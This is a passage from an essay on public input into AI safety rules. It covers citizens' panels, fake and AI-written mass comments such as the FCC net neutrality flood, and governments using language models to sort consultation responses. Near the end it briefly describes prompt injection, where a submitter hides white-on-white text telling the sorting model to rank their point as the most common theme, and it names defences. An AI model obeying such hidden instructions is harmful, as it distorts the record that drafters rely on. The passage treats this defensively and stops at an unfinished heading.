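In an early trial of public drafting in 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans, roughly representative of the population, to propose rules for an AI chatbot and vote on each other's proposals online. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, according to *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023). The researchers merged similar statements and turned the popular ones into a "constitution", a list of principles for training a model. About half of it overlapped with the constitution Anthropic had written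 itself. A model trained on the public version showed less bias across nine social categories than one trained on Anthropic's version and did about equally well on language and maths. But participants voted on statements without debating them, so the exercise involved little deliberation.

*Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (Konya, Schirch and colleagues, 2023) describes a process with more stages. Members of the public discussed a question online, software picked out the points that people from different groups agreed on, and GPT-4 turned those into draft clauses. Experts and the public then revised the draft before a final vote. The process took two weeks, involved more than 1,500 participants and cost about $10,000. The Swiss panel needed 160 days of its members' time, as well as meeting rooms, facilitators and 7,000 letters.

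*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) describes the "Habermas Machine", a system named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas that came closer to an exchange of reasons. People in small groups in Britain each wrote down their opinion on a political question. A language model drafted several group statements, predicted how each member would rank them, and put forward the one with the most support overall. Members then wrote criticisms, and the model revised the statement. In tests with more than 5,000 people, participants preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups moved closer to agreement.

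A code of practice also goes through drafts, criticism and revision, so the method might help its drafters. But the comparison with human mediators is less impressive than it sounds, because those mediators were other participants, not professionals. The system also did not check facts, and in safety rules a popular compromise based on a false claim could do real harm.

By 2025 technology companies were paying for panels about their own products. Six of them, including Meta and Microsoft, worked with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab on a deliberative poll about AI agents, with 503 participants in the United States and India. *People Shaping AI* reports that participants were happy for agents to do low-risk tasks but wary of medical and financial ones. They became more open to risky uses if the agent had to get approval before finalising an action. This finding is useful to drafters because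 it identifies a safeguard that would make risky uses more acceptable.

### Objections to panels

The most serious objection is that whoever writes the briefing can steer the panel. In Lausanne, Salathé's introduction covered Swiss AI initiatives, and the panel later asked for long-term public funding for AI research, naming EPFL and Apertus, a Swiss AI model, as examples. Members rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11. They may well have wanted this funding anyway, since 57% of the people surveyed beforehand trusted universities to develop AI responsibly, but there was no control group to show whether the introduction influenced them. Members also viewed AI more favourably after the panel than before it.

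The same thing happened at Meta's forums. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) lists results from ten national groups at events between 2023 and 2025. In all ten, the share of people who saw AI as having a positive impact on their lives rose, by between 1.1 percentage points (South Africa) and 11.8 (Turkey). People may warm to a technology as they learn about it, but they may also warm to it because the sponsor sells it.

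Organisers reply that they have safeguards against steering. At the November 2025 forum on AI glasses, where 319 Americans took part, an advisory committee vetted the briefing, which gave arguments for and against each proposal, and experts with competing views answered questions. The outcome was awkward for Meta, which sells such glasses, because opposition to glasses whose AI determines when to record rose from 54.7% to 72.7%, with much of the increase coming from people who had been undecided. But 20% of participants agreed that the AI-moderated discussion platform sometimes tried to influence the group's opinions. The published tables also compare participants with the control group only before the event, which makes the control group less useful than it should be. The safeguards also leave the sponsor in charge of the questions. This forum asked how people should use AI glasses, which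 assumes that companies will sell them.

Critics also doubt that ordinary people can learn enough in a few days. When the glasses forum tested this, participants had learned the vocabulary but not much about how the systems work. The share who could identify a correct description of frontier AI, the most advanced models, rose from 51.2% to 78.7%. For hallucinations, the false statements that language models produce, it rose from 38.4% to 55%. But only 13.4% could say what kind of data language models use, barely up from 12% beforehand.

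A panel shouldn't be asked whether a particular test can detect a dangerous ability. It can reasonably say how much risk is acceptable in exchange for a useful product, or how soon the public should hear about an accident, because experts have no special authority on those questions. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI* makes a similar argument about politically unbiased AI, saying that no definition written by experts will satisfy every side because of polarisation.

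Finally, the sponsor can ignore the result. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* summarises what participants wanted and calls public consultation "an important step", but doesn't commit the company to any change. Joelle Pineau, chief AI officer of Cohere, another sponsor, said the findings highlighted the importance of areas the company already focused on. EPFL describes its panel's proposals as a basis for further reflection. None of these sponsors promised to explain which proposals it would reject and why.

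A sponsor could fairly easily fix that in advance by promising, before the first meeting, to answer every recommendation in writing by a fixed date. It could still reject a recommendation, but it would have to give a reason. DemocracyNext, a nonprofit that promotes citizens' assemblies, devotes one of the three main parts of its *Assembling an Assembly Guide* to what happens after the panel meets.

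Some advocates would rather have no sponsor. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026), an essay written with Taiwan's cyber ambassador Audrey Tang, proposes an assembly that represents humanity and is independent of AI companies and national governments. Landemore and Tang argue that companies and countries would slow down together if each could trust the others to do the same, and that this requires verification and a witness everyone finds credible. Evaluators hired by the companies, who judge them against the companies' own risk thresholds, can't be that witness. This is a good argument for independence, but an independent assembly is easier to ignore because no government or company has to respond to it.

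### Using more than one rule

An organiser can combine rules for choosing who takes part. The EU's Conference on the Future of Europe in 2021–22 had an online platform with 5 million visitors and four panels of 200 randomly selected citizens, according to a Fortune (2023) essay that proposes something similar for AI. The platform let anyone contribute, and the panels gave a balanced group time to consider the issues properly. In March 2026 an assembly of invited stakeholders in Edinburgh called for a permanent citizens' assembly on AI, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI*.

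Colorado allows a direct comparison of the rules for choosing participants. In October 2025, five months before the working group announced its agreement, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab ran a deliberative poll on proposals from the same state law. *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* reports 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67. Comparing the poll's answers with the agreement clause by clause would show where the working group accepted terms that the public, after hearing the arguments, did not want.

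## Mass, fake and AI-written comments

People who complain about "fake comments" can mean form letters, letters signed with someone else's name without that person's consent, or text written by a chatbot. Only the second is always dishonest, so drafters who treat all three alike will either throw out honest submissions or let forgeries through.

A mass comment campaign consists of many identical or nearly identical comments organized by one sponsor. Most senders are usually real people who agree with the letter they send, like those who copied the climate letters that Holm and Goodwin counted. A falsely attributed comment carries the name of someone who did not submit it. A computer-generated comment has content produced by software rather than a person. These definitions follow ACUS's *Managing Mass, Computer-Generated, and Falsely Attributed Comments* (2021), which advises agencies on all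 three and warns against handling them the same way.

One comment can fit several of these descriptions, but an AI-written comment isn't necessarily fake. Someone who has never commented on a rule can ask a chatbot to turn rough notes into a letter that still expresses their own view. *Modernizing the Regulatory Comment Process* (Revesz, 2024), written while Revesz headed the White House office that reviews regulations, gives this as an example of how AI might help commenters. A campaigner can also forge a comment without AI by typing a letter and signing it with a name from the phone book.

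A forged name matters more to drafters when the comment relies on the writer's experience. They can judge an argument that a risk threshold is too high without knowing who wrote it. But an account of a failed safety test at the writer's own laboratory is of very little use unless the writer really worked there. ACUS made a similar point about commenters who claim "situational knowledge". Whatever the comment contains, the people whose names were forged have a grievance.

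### Twenty-two million comments on net neutrality

In 2017, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) was preparing to repeal its net neutrality rules, which stopped broadband providers from blocking or slowing websites, or charging companies more for faster delivery. The FCC received nearly 18 million fake comments on the repeal. The office of New York's attorney general, Letitia James, traced more than 8.5 million of them to a campaign funded by the broadband industry and more than 7.7 million to one 19-year-old student. It could not find the source of another 1.6 million, many of which had mailing addresses outside the United States (Arbel, 2021, *New York Attorney General*).

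Broadband for America, a group whose members include AT&T and Comcast, spent $4.2 million on the industry campaign supporting the repeal, or about 49 cents per comment. It hired six lead generators, companies that collect consumers' contact details for marketers. According to Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021), the lead generators were supposed to persuade people to comment by offering prizes such as gift cards.

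Law & Crime's *The FCC Received 22 Million Comments* explains that nearly 80% of the campaign's comments came through a technique called co-registration. A consumer gives personal details in return for a reward, and a request to join the campaign appears alongside the offer. The rewards ranged from discounted children's films to free trials of "male enhancement" products. The companies fabricated the responses by copying names and addresses they already held and reporting that these people had agreed to take part. Even if done honestly, this would have been a poor way to find out what people thought about broadband regulation. One company used details stolen in a data breach and posted online. One comment urging the FCC to drop net neutrality was in the name of Kenneth Langsam, a New Yorker who had died seven years earlier.

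James's office found no evidence that the broadband companies or their lobbying firm had direct knowledge of the fraud, so it did not find that they had broken New York law. But it found that the campaign's organisers had ignored red flags and hidden the industry's involvement. Three of the lead generators agreed to pay $4.4 million in total, slightly more than the campaign had cost. They had also worked on more than 100 other advocacy campaigns, which helped produce over a million comments on federal rules.

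The student's comments supported net neutrality. They were generated by automated software under invented names, so no real person's consent had to be faked. Another 1.6 million fake comments, of unknown origin, also supported net neutrality, bringing the totals to about 9.3 million fakes in favour of the rules and 8.5 million against. Anyone tallying the comments to learn what Americans wanted would mostly have counted submissions from one student and six marketing companies.

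In internal documents, the industry described the aim of the comments as giving Ajit Pai, the FCC chair, "volume and intellectual cover". Pai already favoured repeal, and the industry does not seem to have expected the comments to change his mind. A large number of comments helps an official defend a decision they have already made, but the number loses most of that use if the consultation's rules forbid drafters to cite it.

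### The South Coast emails

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. Its staff spent nearly two years on two rules that would have encouraged a switch from gas heaters to electric heat pumps. Manufacturers could still have sold gas heaters but would have paid a fee on each one. The district estimated that the rules would prevent about 2,500 premature deaths. In June 2025 its board rejected them by 7 votes to 5, after receiving more than 20,000 emails opposing them. Most items on its agenda attract fewer than ten comments.

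The emails came through CiviClick, which advertises an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, hired the company. He is a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of the gas utility SoCalGas, and he did not answer questions about who paid for the campaign. In a sponsored article he credited the emails with making "a massive difference in turning the tide", as Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, said the company had contacted more than half a million people from its database of advocates. If so, roughly 4% responded. That rate is plausible for people who have joined campaigns before, so the number of emails alone does not show that anything was wrong.

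The district's staff had more specific reasons for suspicion. One email thanked Wayne Nastri, the district's executive officer, for opposing a rule that his own agency had written. Several messages came from a single CiviClick address but appeared to be from different people. Staff contacted 172 of the supposed senders to ask about the comments. Five replied: two confirmed that they had sent a letter, and three said they knew nothing about it.

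Three denials out of five is too small a sample to give a rate. Even if the five were a random draw from all the senders, the true share of unauthorised emails could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. They were probably not a random draw, because someone who is surprised to learn of a letter in their name may be keener to reply than someone who remembers sending it. The district said that it could not reach a definitive conclusion. The check does establish that at least three people found their names on letters they knew nothing about, which would justify a larger check.

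Whether AI wrote the emails is disputed. The headline of Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprint of the Los Angeles Times investigation that exposed the campaign, goes further than the article, which acknowledges that it was unclear how CiviClick had used AI. Clevinger later denied using AI tools in this campaign, though he confirmed that the company offers clients AI that personalises messages. A Sierra Club adviser who had supported the rules doubted the denial. Even if Clevinger is right, his denial covers only how the text was written and doesn't answer the complaint of the three people who had never heard of their own letters.

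In March 2026, 22 state and local officials asked California's attorney general and four district attorneys to open a formal investigation, according to Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026). The Sierra Club sent the letter and is an interested party. Takemura reported that month that no formal investigation had begun. The district was considering checking the emails more aggressively and using a secure portal for future comments.

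Nobody can say that the emails decided the vote, because there is no public record of how each member intended to vote beforehand or how much they believed the emails. Agency insiders told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the vote, and two members switching sides would have reversed the 7–5 result. But the board was also under other pressure. Klink claimed that almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups had opposed the rules too. The Trump-appointed US attorney in Los Angeles had warned the board that he would challenge any ban or penalty on gas appliances in court. About 250 people joined the meeting, and many of the opponents worried about the cost of upgrading their homes.

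Similar complaints have come from North Carolina, where two county commissioners answered CiviClick emails supporting a gas pipeline and found that the constituents named on them had not written. In the San Francisco Bay Area, ten people told a newspaper that they had not sent the comments submitted in their names against air-quality rules. That campaign used a different platform, Speak4. Green (2026) reported in *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* that the group behind the campaign had claimed victory after regulators recommended delaying rules that would eventually phase out gas water heaters in 2.8 million homes. SEJ's *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy* (2026) describes officials in several parts of the country receiving large numbers of apparently fake messages against renewable energy. Nearly all the recent cases concern energy, though that may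 be partly because environmental groups have been looking for them.

### How many comments is normal?

Staff at the South Coast district noticed the campaign because 20,000 comments were unusual there. Large numbers have become much more common on regulations.gov, where most US federal agencies collect comments. In *How Many Comments is a Lot?*, Marcum and Paine (2026) analysed 19.77 million published comments in about 62,000 rulemaking dockets, the public files for individual rules. Agencies published an average of about 46,000 comments a year from 2000 to 2007, 279,000 a year from 2008 to 2015, and 1.52 million a year from 2016 to 2025. The early figures are less reliable because agencies moved to the site gradually. The data exclude the net neutrality comments because the FCC runs its own system.

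This growth came from more frequent large, organised responses to a small number of dockets, not from agencies opening more dockets. Statisticians call this kind of distribution heavy-tailed, which means that a few extreme cases account for much of the total and the average is a poor guide to a typical case. For instance, a 2026 proposal to change the rules for federal grants drew 164,654 published comments, about 0.8% of all the comments in the dataset. A body that drafts AI safety rules should therefore expect a manageable number of comments in most consultations and an overwhelming number in a few, and it may not know in advance which consultations those will be.

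News reports said that the grants proposal had received half a million comments. The figure came from the "comments received" number on regulations.gov, which anyone could inflate until September 2026. According to *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov* (Marcum and Haddad, 2026), the comment form had a question about whether each uploaded file represented several commenters. Anyone who ticked yes could enter a number from 1 to 999,999, which the site added to the total. Marcum and Haddad tested this on a Bureau of Land Management docket, where the count went from 310 to more than a million by the next day.

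The question was sensible, since a group that files a petition needs some way to say how many people signed it. ACUS had encouraged campaigns to file one comment with many signatures. But the site seems to have accepted any number people entered. The General Services Administration, which runs the site, removed the question on 4 September 2026 but did not correct the old totals.

Marcum and Haddad also compared the number of comments received with the number posted for a random sample of 300 proposed rules. The two numbers were close for most rules but very different for a few.

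| Docket | Received | Posted | Probable reason for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bureau of Land Management test | 1,037,743 | 4,477 | Marcum and Haddad's own entry |
| Maintenance order for one Airbus model | 656,575 | 4 | Unproven, but they could think of no cause other than inflation |
| Federal grants proposal | 496,606 | 164,654 | Inflation |
| Waters of the United States rule | 121,798 | 2,095 | The Environmental Protection Agency posts one sample letter for each campaign |

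The last row shows that not every gap is fraud. Posted counts are also not comparable between agencies, because some publish every copy of a form letter and others publish one.

### Can anyone spot AI text?

In October 2019 Max Weiss, a student at Harvard, tested how easily a language model could flood a real consultation. He trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that is very weak by the standards of 2026, on old comments about Medicaid, the US health programme for people with low incomes. A bot then submitted 1,001 of the model's comments on a proposed change to Idaho's programme, more than half of the 1,810 received. Weiss told the officials what he had done and withdrew the comments. He also asked people to tell machine-written comments from human ones, and they did no better than guessing. He described the experiment in *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites Cannot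 Be Distinguished from Human Submissions* (2019).

Untrained readers have not improved much since. In *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman, 2023), 4,600 people tried to identify AI-written personal profiles and were right only 50–52% of the time. They tended to trust text that used contractions or mentioned family, which a model can easily imitate. Practice helps a good deal. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) had five people who often use chatbots for writing vote on whether articles were AI-written, and the majority was wrong about only one article in 300. An agency could hire such readers, but the study tested them on whole articles, and many public comments are only a sentence or two long.

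Early detection software was unreliable and unfair. Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, ran seven detectors on 91 English-test essays by non-native speakers, and on average the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of the essays as AI-generated. Newer tools are much better. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, found that the best commercial detector made almost no errors, even on passages of under 50 words. But developers release new AI models every few months, so a detector that worked well in 2025 may not work as well in late 2026.

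Even a very accurate detector of AI-written comments that wrongly flagged only 1% of human comments would falsely accuse 200 people in a docket with 20,000 human comments. Its correct flags would mostly identify people who used a chatbot to express their own views, which is neither forbidden nor a reason to ignore their comments. US law gives "interested persons" the right to comment, and Balla, Bull, Dooling and colleagues (2021) note in *Mass, Computer-Generated, and Fraudulent Comments* that a comment written by an algorithm may therefore raise a legal question. That question is harder when no person chose to send the comment than when someone used the software as a writing tool.

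The more serious difficulty for drafters is that AI-written text varies. Staff can use software to group identical letters, but a model can word the same argument in 10,000 different ways, or invent a hundred minor objections that each seem to need an answer. The industry paid 49 cents for each forged comment in 2017, and a language model can now write a longer and more original one for a small fraction of a cent.

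### Defences, and whom they keep out

Each of the usual defences was designed against a particular kind of abuse and does little about the others.

| Defence | What it stops | What gets past it | Whom it may deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to tell people from software | Simple scripts that submit thousands of comments | Paid workers, and software that can solve the puzzle | People with poor eyesight or old devices |
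| Email confirmation, a link the sender must click | Comments that give a real person's own address without permission | Invented people with new accounts | People who miss the message or rarely use email |
| Sample checks of named senders | Nothing on the day, but they can expose large-scale forgery | A few forgeries among many real comments | Almost nobody |
| Identity proof, such as an official document | Most stolen names and invented people | Real people who lend their names for a reward | Whistleblowers, people without papers, and anyone wary of the organiser |
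| One entry per campaign | The advantage of sending the same letter many times | Campaigns that vary their wording or hide their sponsor | People who want their own letter on the record |

Regulations.gov was using reCAPTCHA v2, a Google product, in November 2024, when Revesz wrote that further checks were on the way. That year, Plesner, Vontobel and Wattenhofer reported in *Breaking reCAPTCHAv2* that their image-recognition software could solve all of its puzzles. A CAPTCHA still deters the laziest attackers and costs the organiser almost nothing. As ACUS pointed out, it was never meant to show who a commenter is. It also does nothing about campaigns that submit in bulk through the direct connection regulations.gov offers to identifiable organisations. For those, it makes more sense to hold the submitter responsible. James's office recommended that agencies hold advocacy groups and their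 vendors accountable for comments they file on other people's behalf. An organiser could require a campaign to keep proof of consent and ask to see it for 100 names picked at random.

Confirming comments by email at submission avoids an ambiguity that arises when staff check them afterwards. When the South Coast staff wrote to 172 people, 167 did not reply, and nobody could tell whether their letters were forged or they were just busy. If the district had sent a link at the time of submission and counted only the confirmed letters, it would have known how to treat letters from people who didn't reply. The count would have missed some genuine comments, which is unfair to people in a hurry, who are as entitled to an opinion as anyone else. A compromise is to consider the arguments in unconfirmed comments but leave those comments out of any count. A message that says "we have received a comment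 in your name" also alerts the victims of forgery, most of whom would otherwise never find out.

Sample checks are cheap, but organisers need to plan for low response rates. To estimate the share of forged comments to within 10 percentage points, an organiser needs about 100 replies. At the South Coast response rate of 3%, that means writing to more than 3,000 people, so telephone calls or a second letter would probably be a better use of staff time. Organisers should also say in advance what they will do with the result, for instance that they will disregard a campaign's numbers if more than a tenth of the people reached deny taking part. Otherwise, people will argue about what to do when they already know which side the decision would hurt.

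Requiring commenters to prove their identity is the strongest defence, but it also has the biggest drawback. In AI safety it would deter some of the people drafters most need to hear from, such as an engineer at a model developer who knows that a published safety test is useless. An organiser can reduce this problem by checking identity in private and publishing the comment without a name, though some engineers would not trust the organiser to keep their identity secret. Organisers could reasonably require proof only for comments whose value depends on who wrote them, since a logical argument about a clause can be judged without knowing its author.

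The EU's drafters had an easier job than the FCC because participants had to sign up first and sent only a few hundred submissions on each draft, so staff could check any doubtful one individually. But none of the defences in the table would catch a company that takes part several times through groups it funds, because those participants are all real.

### What ACUS has advised

The 2021 advice from ACUS is mostly about handling comments after they arrive. Agencies should flag or separately store comments they know are computer-generated, and record in the docket that they have done so. People who find their names on comments they did not send should be able to ask for removal or anonymity, even after the deadline. If an agency relies on a comment it knows is falsely attributed, it should publish an anonymised version and disclose this in the final rule. A body drafting a voluntary code could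 adopt these sensible rules without a change in the law, but they only work if someone notices that a comment is computer-generated or falsely attributed.

ACUS's advice deliberately omits how much weight agencies should give to the number of comments on each side. Randolph May, a senior fellow of ACUS who had filed comments in every FCC proceeding on net neutrality for 15 years, supported the advice on that understanding. In a separate statement, he endorsed a colleague's warning against the "widespread but mistaken public belief" that a rulemaking is a plebiscite. Marcum and Paine note that the law does not require agencies to consider the volume of comments. They add that a high count can still serve as a rough "social barometer", and elected officials, like some members of the South Coast board, have reason to care about 20,000 emails from apparent constituents. Drafters who want to know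 what the public thinks would do better to commission a survey and to state in the call for comments that they will not count submissions. Such a statement would also give people less reason to forge comments in bulk.

ACUS returned to the subject in April 2026, when it advertised for consultants to study how agencies receive, analyse and answer public comments, including their use of contractors and AI tools (Notice & Comment, *ACUS Update*, 2026). The total fee is at most $25,000. In October it asked for the public's views by 28 December 2026 (PRIA, *Gov Wants Tips on Faster App Decisions*, 2026). The full membership is due to take up the project in December 2027 or June 2028, at least six years after the earlier advice.

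## Turning thousands of submissions into a list of issues

Before drafters can respond to several thousand submissions, someone has to sort them into an issue log, a public list of each distinct objection with the drafters' answer and any change to the text. Drafters can't answer an objection that gets lost in the sorting. Staff used to read every submission themselves or pay consultants to do it, as happened with some of the input to the EU code. Governments now use language models for much of the reading.

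### A worked example

In an invented example, a draft code requires providers to spend 30 days testing a model for dangerous abilities before release. The organiser receives 404 comments that pass its authenticity checks. Supporters of a campaign sent 400 copies of comment A, and the other four comments arrived once each.

- A: "Thirty days is too short to test a model properly."
- B: "As a nurse, I think thirty days is too short to test a model properly."
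- C: "Companies need more than a month for safety checks."
- D: "Thirty days is too long to test a model properly."
- E: "One month is not enough, and tests before release miss abilities that customers add later by fine-tuning." (Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new data.)

Removing exact duplicates is easy. Software keeps one copy of A and records that 400 people sent it.

Finding near-duplicates such as B requires a measure of similarity. A simple measure, the Jaccard similarity, divides the number of distinct words that two texts share by the number of distinct words in both combined. A has ten distinct words, and B has the same ten plus four more, so they score 10/14, or 0.71. D shares nine words with A out of eleven, which gives 0.82. An organiser who merged everything above 0.7 would correctly group the nurse's submission with the campaign, but would also include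 D, which makes the opposite request. C makes the same argument as A but scores only 0.06, because the only word they share is "a". Many systems compare runs of several words instead, which works well for lengthy form letters, but somebody still has to look at the words that differ.

To match C with A, software has to compare their meanings. A language model can turn each text into an embedding, a list of hundreds of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Software usually compares two lists by cosine similarity, which multiplies them number by number, adds up the products, and divides the total by the magnitudes of both lists. A list's magnitude is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. With lists of only two numbers, if A were (4, 3) and C were (3, 4), the products would add up to 24 and both magnitudes would be 5, so the similarity would be 24/25, or 0.96.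 A comment about copyright at (−3, 4) would score 0 against A. A and D often get similar embeddings too, because both are about the length of testing, so the software also has to record which side each comment takes.

E makes two points. Unless someone splits it before the grouping starts, it will probably be grouped with A and the point about fine-tuning will be lost. After grouping, staff or a model write one neutral sentence for each group, and the drafters fill in the rest.

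| Issue | Raised by | Drafters' answer | Change to the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thirty days is too short | A, B, C, E (403 people) | Agree for the most capable models, whose tests take longer | 60 days for those models |
| Thirty days is too long | D | Disagree, because D offers no evidence that proper tests can finish sooner | None |
| Tests before release miss abilities added by fine-tuning | E | Agree | New duty to retest after release |

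Each entry should link to the original comments, so that anyone can check whether the one-sentence version is fair.

### Consult in Britain

The UK government runs about 600 consultations a year, and some attract more than 100,000 responses. Its Incubator for AI, a team that builds software for civil servants, developed a tool called Consult to sort the responses. According to DSIT's *Consult*, from the UK science and technology department, the tool judges whether each response agrees with the proposal, generates themes, merges similar ones and rewords them neutrally. Policy staff then approve the list of themes, and the tool matches them to responses.

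The team scored Consult against human reviewers with a measure called F1, which combines the share of the reviewer's themes that the tool found with the share of the tool's themes that the reviewer accepted. F1 is twice the product of the two shares divided by their sum. If a reviewer gives comment E the themes "too short" and "fine-tuning" and the tool finds only the first, the shares are 1/2 and 1, and F1 is 0.67. The final score is the average F1 over all responses.

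Makinson, Lowe and colleagues (2025), in *Consult Evaluation*, tested the tool on a Scottish Government consultation about non-surgical cosmetic procedures. Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) describes a larger test on proposed changes to disability benefits, in which 125 people checked 87,738 responses.

| | Cosmetic procedures | Disability benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Average F1 against one reviewer | 0.76 | 0.816 |
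| Responses the reviewer left unchanged | 60% | 73% |
| Themes reviewers added | 1,671 | 19,047 |
| Themes reviewers removed | 763 | 6,498 |
| Responses marked "other" or "none of the above" | 14% | 4.5% |
| Median time to check a response | 23 seconds | 19 seconds |

In the benefits test, two human reviewers chose identical themes for 65% of responses, with an F1 of 0.710. The Incubator concluded that Consult agreed with reviewers more than they agreed with each other. But the reviewers were correcting themes that Consult had already ticked, and accepting a tick is easier than questioning it in 19 seconds. The human reviewers were also compared with each other in an earlier phase, before policy experts gave further feedback on the themes.

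Consult's scores on responses from an organised campaign differed widely between two set-ups. When two people checked each response, Consult scored 0.46 and 0.42 against them, and they scored 0.48 against each other. In a later phase, when one person checked each response, Consult scored 0.86. The team found this encouraging, but the increase was probably partly due to the themes or the reviewing. A fairer test would have people label responses before they see the tool's answers.

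In both tests, reviewers added themes two or three times as often as they removed them, so Consult mostly erred by missing points. That is worse for drafters than including extra points, because an extra point wastes only a minute of their time, but a missed one will never be answered.

The average score also barely changes when software misses a rare point. If software sorted all 404 invented comments perfectly except that it missed the fine-tuning point in E, its average F1 would be 0.999. The evaluators mainly wanted to know whether the tool ranked the common themes in the right order, and in the benefits test they left themes below 5% of responses out of that comparison. This is reasonable for a ministry that wants to know what most people said. But the fine-tuning objection, which only 0.2% of the senders raised, might be the most useful comment the drafters receive.

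### Canada's AI strategy

Canada has used language models to read submissions about AI policy. In 2024, the Treasury Board, which oversees the public service, used Microsoft Copilot to help summarise online submissions on its own AI strategy, according to its *Consultations on the AI Strategy for the Federal Public Service*. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED) used language models on a larger scale in October 2025, when more than 11,300 respondents gave over 64,600 answers to 26 questions in a 30-day consultation on the national AI strategy. ISED's *Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy* (2026) lists the four models that sorted the answers into themes: Cohere Command A, GPT-5 nano, Claude Haiku and Gemini Flash.

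Staff checked the work at several stages, and the department put the success rate at 90% or more. If that rate applied to all the answers, up to 6,460 of them could have ended up in the wrong place. BetaKit's *Ottawa releases findings from AI task force and public consultation* points out that ISED did not explain its prompts or what it counted as success. Some of the report's own text came straight from the models. (The English edition prints the paragraph disclosing this twice, nearly word for word.)

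The department also used the models on 32 reports from its 28-member expert task force and published those reports, so outsiders could compare them with the summary. *An Illusion of Consensus* (Geist, 2026) found that the summary had played down the hard choices. Some experts wanted regulation quickly, while others warned that broad rules would slow adoption and put Canadian firms at a disadvantage. The summary presented public trust as a goal everyone shared. Geist had ChatGPT and Perplexity summarise the same reports, but asked them for areas of disagreement as well as themes. The difference between the summaries may therefore come from what the department asked its models to look for, or from officials' editing, more than from the models. An organiser can avoid the first problem by asking the models for disagreements too.

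ISED reported that respondents were divided between optimism and scepticism about AI. But Attard-Frost, in *Canada's new AI strategy is off to a bad start*, objected that readers could not tell how often conflicting views came up or how the department would weigh them. BetaKit's *We ran the numbers on Canada's AI consultation* tried to fill the gap by counting keywords in the answers. ISED deserves credit for publishing those answers, since the count would have been impossible without them.

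### American agencies

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) was an early user of language models for this task. For a rule on Head Start, a preschool programme for low-income families, a model tagged comments by topic, sentiment and intent, and drafted a summary for each topic. HHS's *Analyzing Public Comments on Proposed Rule* records that policy experts chose most of the topics and refined the summaries, and that HHS retired the system in February 2024.

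By August 2026 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using a generative AI tool to label comments as supporting, opposing or neutral, according to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026). These labels help to count how many commenters take each position but don't record their reasons. The Department of Transportation was using AI agents to categorise comments. It had also reportedly planned to have Google's Gemini write proposed rules, according to *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026). If an agency used one model for both jobs, the model would be sorting objections to its own draft.

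Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, described a more ambitious tool called SweetREX, which was in development in August 2025. It was meant to pick regulations to repeal, analyse hundreds of thousands of comments and draft the final rule, with human oversight at the agency's discretion.

Former officials told Bloomberg that courts might overturn rules made this way. Agencies must show reasoned decision-making, and nobody can fully trace how most AI systems reach a conclusion. An issue log would reduce that problem, because a judge could compare a comment with the agency's answer without knowing how the software sorted it.

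### Who chooses the categories

Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Disagree*, gave four language models the same 1,260 comments on a US rule about the foods that shops must stock to accept food benefits. The models were 91–96% accurate at identifying whether a comment supported the rule. When they made up their own themes, they produced between 137 and 237 on average, and all four gave the same theme to only 1.4% of comments. When they were given 17 categories written by experts, all four agreed on 29.9% of comments, but their accuracy on themes ranged from 41% to 70%.

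Some of this disagreement arises because the models had to choose one main argument for each comment. One convenience store worker complained that the rule would make food spoil and that shops also needed room for other products. The models labelled the comment "small store burden", "inventory waste" and, twice, "small business impact". These are all fair readings. The models would have disagreed less if they had first split each comment into separate points.

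A fixed list produces more agreement partly because it leaves less room for other themes. In the Scottish test, reviewers marked nearly 800 responses "other", while Consult did so 47 times, so the software rarely flagged a missing theme. The reviewers later realised that most of the missing themes had been in Consult's first, longer list and were lost when it was shortened. Shortening the list, whether a person or a model does it, therefore affects which objections reach the drafters. Staff can still have good reason to change the list. The Scottish staff split a theme about "all protected characteristics" into one for each characteristic because they knew which decisions they had to make.

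Summarising causes further losses. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested models on summaries of 1,000 opinions, and every model represented minority views less well than other views.

### Comments written for the machine

Language models may follow instructions in a document as if they came from the user, which makes them vulnerable to prompt injection. A submitter could hide a line in white text on a white page telling the software to list their point as the most common theme. Copies of a campaign's letter that have been reworded with AI are harder to stop because each one is an ordinary argument, and the software may count them as several themes.

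Organisers can strip out hidden text and restrict the software to choosing labels from a fixed list, so that an instruction injected into a submission can at worst cause a wrong label. But a fixed list makes new objections easier to miss, so somebody should read the submissions that don't fit it well.

### Checking the sorting

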